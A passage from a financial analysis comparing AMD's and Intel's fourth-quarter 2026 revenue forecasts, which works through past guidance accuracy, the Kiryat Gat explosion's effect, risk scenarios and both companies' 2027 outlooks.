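AMD can also pass Intel without meeting its own forecast. If its other businesses stay flat, data center growth of 25% would bring AMD level with the midpoint of Intel's range, and 31% with the top. The data center business grew 27%, or $1.83 billion, in the third quarter. Growing 27% again would put AMD about $0.2 billion above Intel's midpoint, but adding another $1.83 billion would leave it about $0.3 billion short.

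### Which company is responsible for the change

AMD's expected growth supplies 78% of the $4.64 billion swing between the third-quarter results and the fourth-quarter midpoints, and Intel's expected decline supplies 22%.

| Source of the swing | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AMD's data center revenue | $3.62 billion | 78% |
| Fall in Intel's PC revenue | $1.62 billion | 35% |
| Growth in Intel's data center revenue | −$0.61 billion | −13% |
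| **Total** | **$4.64 billion** | **100%** |

(Rounding accounts for the last $0.01 billion.)

The 22% for Intel is the net of two larger, opposing changes. Weak PC sales widen AMD's advantage by $1.62 billion, and server sales offset a little over a third of that.

The split also depends on where the companies finish within their ranges. AMD's growth accounts for 67% of the swing if both finish at the bottom and 89% if both finish at the top. If AMD's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Intel would remain $2.1 billion ahead even after its expected decline.

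Over a full year, both companies' revenue grows, so a decline at Intel explains none of the change. Intel led by $3.4 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. The midpoints imply that its revenue will have grown by $1.8 billion since then, or 13%, and AMD's by $6.7 billion, which would put AMD ahead. Compared with the segment revenue Intel reported for that quarter, DCAI would be up by nearly 70% and the PC group down by about 21%.

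### Adding back the explosion

Adding back the $300 million that Intel expects to lose to the Kiryat Gat explosion would raise the midpoint of its outlook to $15.8 billion and cut AMD's lead from $1.5 billion to $1.2 billion. The two companies' ranges would still not overlap.

Most of the $300 million probably belongs to DCAI, since Intel singled out server shipments when describing the damage. That would raise the DCAI estimate from $7.92 billion to as much as $8.22 billion and AMD's share of the swing from 78% to 84%.

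The adjustment shows what Intel might have forecast without the accident. It should not be added to Intel's eventual results, because the claim that AMD will outsell Intel is about reported revenue. The accident would explain the whole gap between the midpoints only if it cost five times what Intel estimated.

### How accurate past guidance has been

The table compares revenue guidance with results for the last four quarters. The percentages show how far each result was above the midpoint.

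| Quarter | Intel's guidance | Intel's result | AMD's guidance | AMD's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $12.8–13.8 billion | $13.7 billion (+3%) | $9.3–9.9 billion | $10.3 billion (+7%) |
| First quarter of 2026 | $11.7–12.7 billion | $13.6 billion (+11%) | $9.5–10.1 billion | $10.3 billion (+5%) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $13.8–14.8 billion | $16.1 billion (+13%) | $10.9–11.5 billion | $11.5 billion (+3%) |
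| Third quarter of 2026 | $15.8–16.8 billion | $16.5 billion (+1%) | $12.7–13.3 billion | $13.4 billion (+3%) |

Intel's eight straight quarters of revenue above guidance are measured against the midpoint of its range. In the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, revenue was above the midpoint but within the range.

In the other two quarters, however, Intel beat the top of its range by far more than $0.5 billion, with margins of about $0.9 billion in the first quarter and $1.3 billion in the second. A similar result in the fourth quarter would bring Intel to $16.9–17.3 billion, around AMD's midpoint. AMD's lead is therefore less secure than the gap between the two companies' ranges suggests.

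Those surprises were possible because Intel was short of chips and then made more than it had planned. In January, Intel said it expected supply to be lowest in the first quarter. In July, it reported that better factory output had added to second-quarter sales. More supply will help less in the fourth quarter, because PC makers are cutting their orders. If the PC estimate is right, DCAI would have to provide the whole $1.5 billion that Intel needs to reach $17 billion. DCAI's revenue would have to grow 29% from the third quarter, nearly twice the growth Zinsner expects.

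AMD has beaten the top of its range in all four quarters, though only by a few tens of millions of dollars in the second. Reuters' *AMD forecasts fourth-quarter revenue above estimates* (2025) gives the first range, $9.6 billion plus or minus $300 million. AMD's revenue for that quarter included about $390 million from selling the MI308, an older Instinct accelerator, to China. Without those sales, revenue would have been about $9.9 billion, at the top of the range.

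AMD's forecasts have also become harder to meet. The midpoint of its guidance for the first quarter of 2026 was below the previous quarter's revenue. Its third-quarter forecast of about $13 billion, plus or minus $300 million (S&P Global, 2026), implied growth of 13%, and the new forecast implies 27%. Because AMD's last four good results came against easier forecasts, they are only limited evidence that it will meet this one.

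AMD's new range is $510 million either side of the midpoint, up from $300 million a year earlier. Both are about 3% of expected revenue.

Applying each past percentage beat to the new midpoints would put fourth-quarter revenue between $15.7 billion and $17.5 billion for Intel, and between $17.5 billion and $18.2 billion for AMD. The companies would be almost level in two of the 16 possible pairs, where Intel repeats its best result and AMD repeats its 3% beat from either the second or the third quarter of 2026. AMD would be clearly ahead in the other 14. Four quarters are too few to estimate a probability, especially as none includes a sharp fall in Intel's PC sales or a large launch of complete AI racks by AMD.

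### What could keep Intel ahead

Late deliveries of Helios, AMD's AI rack, are the most direct threat to AMD's forecast. If 500 racks slipped past the end of the quarter on December 26, at an assumed $3 million each, AMD's revenue would be $1.5 billion lower, level with the midpoint of Intel's outlook.

Even if delays held AMD's revenue growth to 59% of the forecast increase, its revenue would still equal Intel's $15.5 billion. A PC slump alone would cause that shortfall only if AMD's client and gaming revenue fell about 40% from the third quarter, assuming data center sales stayed on plan.

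Intel could also do better than it expects. It might package more Xeon processors than planned or salvage more wafers from Kiryat Gat, or PC makers might have cut their orders too far and need chips before the end of the year. Only the extra Xeons are likely to be worth much more than a few hundred million dollars, and a shortage of substrates limits how many Intel can package.

A combination is more plausible than either event alone. If AMD missed its midpoint by $0.75 billion, or 4.4%, and Intel beat its own by the same amount, or 4.8%, the companies would tie. Intel has beaten its midpoint by more than that in two of the last four quarters, but AMD has not missed its midpoint in any of them.

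Recent announcements give little reason to change these estimates. On November 18, Intel (2026) announced a wider collaboration with Microsoft on the Azure cloud service, covering Xeon processors and advanced packaging. The collaboration may support later sales, but Intel is already short of Xeons, so the added demand does not increase what it can ship by late December.

AMD also expects to complete two acquisitions by the end of the year: Taalas, which designs chips for running AI models, and World Labs, which develops models that represent physical space. Any revenue they add in the last weeks of the quarter would probably be too small to affect the comparison.

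### The outlooks for 2027

Even if AMD's revenue is higher in the fourth quarter, Intel's will be higher for 2026 as a whole. At the midpoints, Intel's total is $61.7 billion and AMD's is $52.2 billion. AMD expects to overtake Intel in 2027.

| Outlook for 2027 | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | No annual forecast | Growth of more than 80% |
| Servers | Industry CPU shipments up more than 30% | AMD's server revenue to double |
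| PC market shipments | Down about 10% | Down by a double-digit percentage |
| Supply | Tight in the first half, better in the second | Demand above supply, but more parts secured since August |

Growth of 80% in 2027 would bring AMD's revenue to about $94 billion, and Intel would have to grow 52% to match it. AMD could reach that total by growing about 13% each quarter, a slower pace than it has just forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026. Its quarterly revenue would then rise from $17 billion to about $28 billion by the end of 2027.

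Almost all of the growth would have to come from data centers. At 80% of $94 billion, data center revenue would be about $75 billion, up from an estimated $33 billion in 2026. The remaining $19 billion would be about what AMD's other businesses bring in this year, despite the weak PC market.

In August, AMD expected server revenue to grow by more than 70% in 2027. By November, after customers expanded their plans, it expected that revenue to double. It also raised its data center AI forecast, without giving a figure. 东方财富网 describes 80% growth as more than twice AMD's previous long-term target.

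AMD's server forecast is much more ambitious than Intel's view of the market. If industry shipments rise 30%, AMD's server revenue can double only if its share of shipments multiplied by its revenue per processor rises 54%. Intel's chip shortage could provide some of that increase by sending customers to AMD, and the new Venice processors may sell at higher prices. But Intel and the makers of Arm-based processors are also trying to expand their server sales.

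AMD could fall well short of its 80% growth forecast and still have more revenue than Intel in 2027. If Intel's revenue grew 20% that year, to $74 billion, AMD's would need to grow 42%. If Intel's revenue stayed flat, AMD's would need to grow 18%.

### The case for a lasting lead

AMD's advantage comes from its large accelerator business, a market where Intel sells very little. Both companies are selling more server CPUs. Intel is preparing a competing accelerator, the GPU D-Series (formerly Crescent Island), but a new accelerator needs time to win customers and reach volume production. AMD already has five large customers running workloads on its racks.

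The timing of Intel's problems also favors AMD, because Intel expects both weak PC demand and a tight supply of server chips in the first half of 2027.

If DCAI's quarterly revenue in 2027 averaged 50% more than the fourth-quarter estimate and Intel's other revenue stayed at its fourth-quarter level, Intel's revenue for the year would be about $78 billion. That would be an excellent result for Intel, but $16 billion less than AMD expects its own revenue to be.

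Server demand is growing enough for both companies to expand, so AMD's lead does not depend on Intel's server business failing. Su expects the server CPU market to reach about $220 billion by 2030, close to Lip-Bu Tan's estimate of more than $200 billion within five years.

### The case for a brief lead

AMD's $1.5 billion lead is small compared with recent changes in both companies' revenue. If AMD stayed at $17 billion a quarter, Intel could catch up by raising DCAI revenue 19% above the fourth-quarter estimate. At the third quarter's growth of about $1.1 billion, that would take less than two quarters.

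A PC recovery would do the same. If CCPG's revenue returned to its third-quarter level, Intel would gain $1.62 billion and move slightly ahead of AMD, if AMD's revenue stayed the same. AMD would gain less from the same percentage recovery because its PC business is less than half the size of Intel's. But neither company expects PCs to recover soon.

Because AMD depends on a few customers, its revenue could stall or fall for a quarter even if demand over the year remains strong. A laboratory that has just installed thousands of accelerators may wait for its next building or power connection before buying more. Customers could also wait for the MI500, AMD's next accelerator generation.

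Intel's supply should improve later in 2027, when it also plans to launch Diamond Rapids, its next Xeon generation. Blackwood reports that Intel and Oracle's cloud business have agreed on a multiyear collaboration that includes systems built around Diamond Rapids. With new products and more capacity, Intel could win back some customers who bought AMD's processors because they could not get Xeons.

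The argument that AMD's lead will be brief depends on its growth stopping or nearly stopping, since every calculation in which Intel catches up quickly holds AMD's revenue close to $17 billion. One delayed group of racks could keep revenue at that level for a quarter. But for AMD to fall back to second place for most of 2027, its annual growth would have to drop to less than one-fourth of its forecast, even if Intel's revenue did not grow at all. AMD's lead is most secure in the first half of 2027, when Intel is short of both PC demand and server chips, and more exposed in the second half, when Intel expects to have more to sell.
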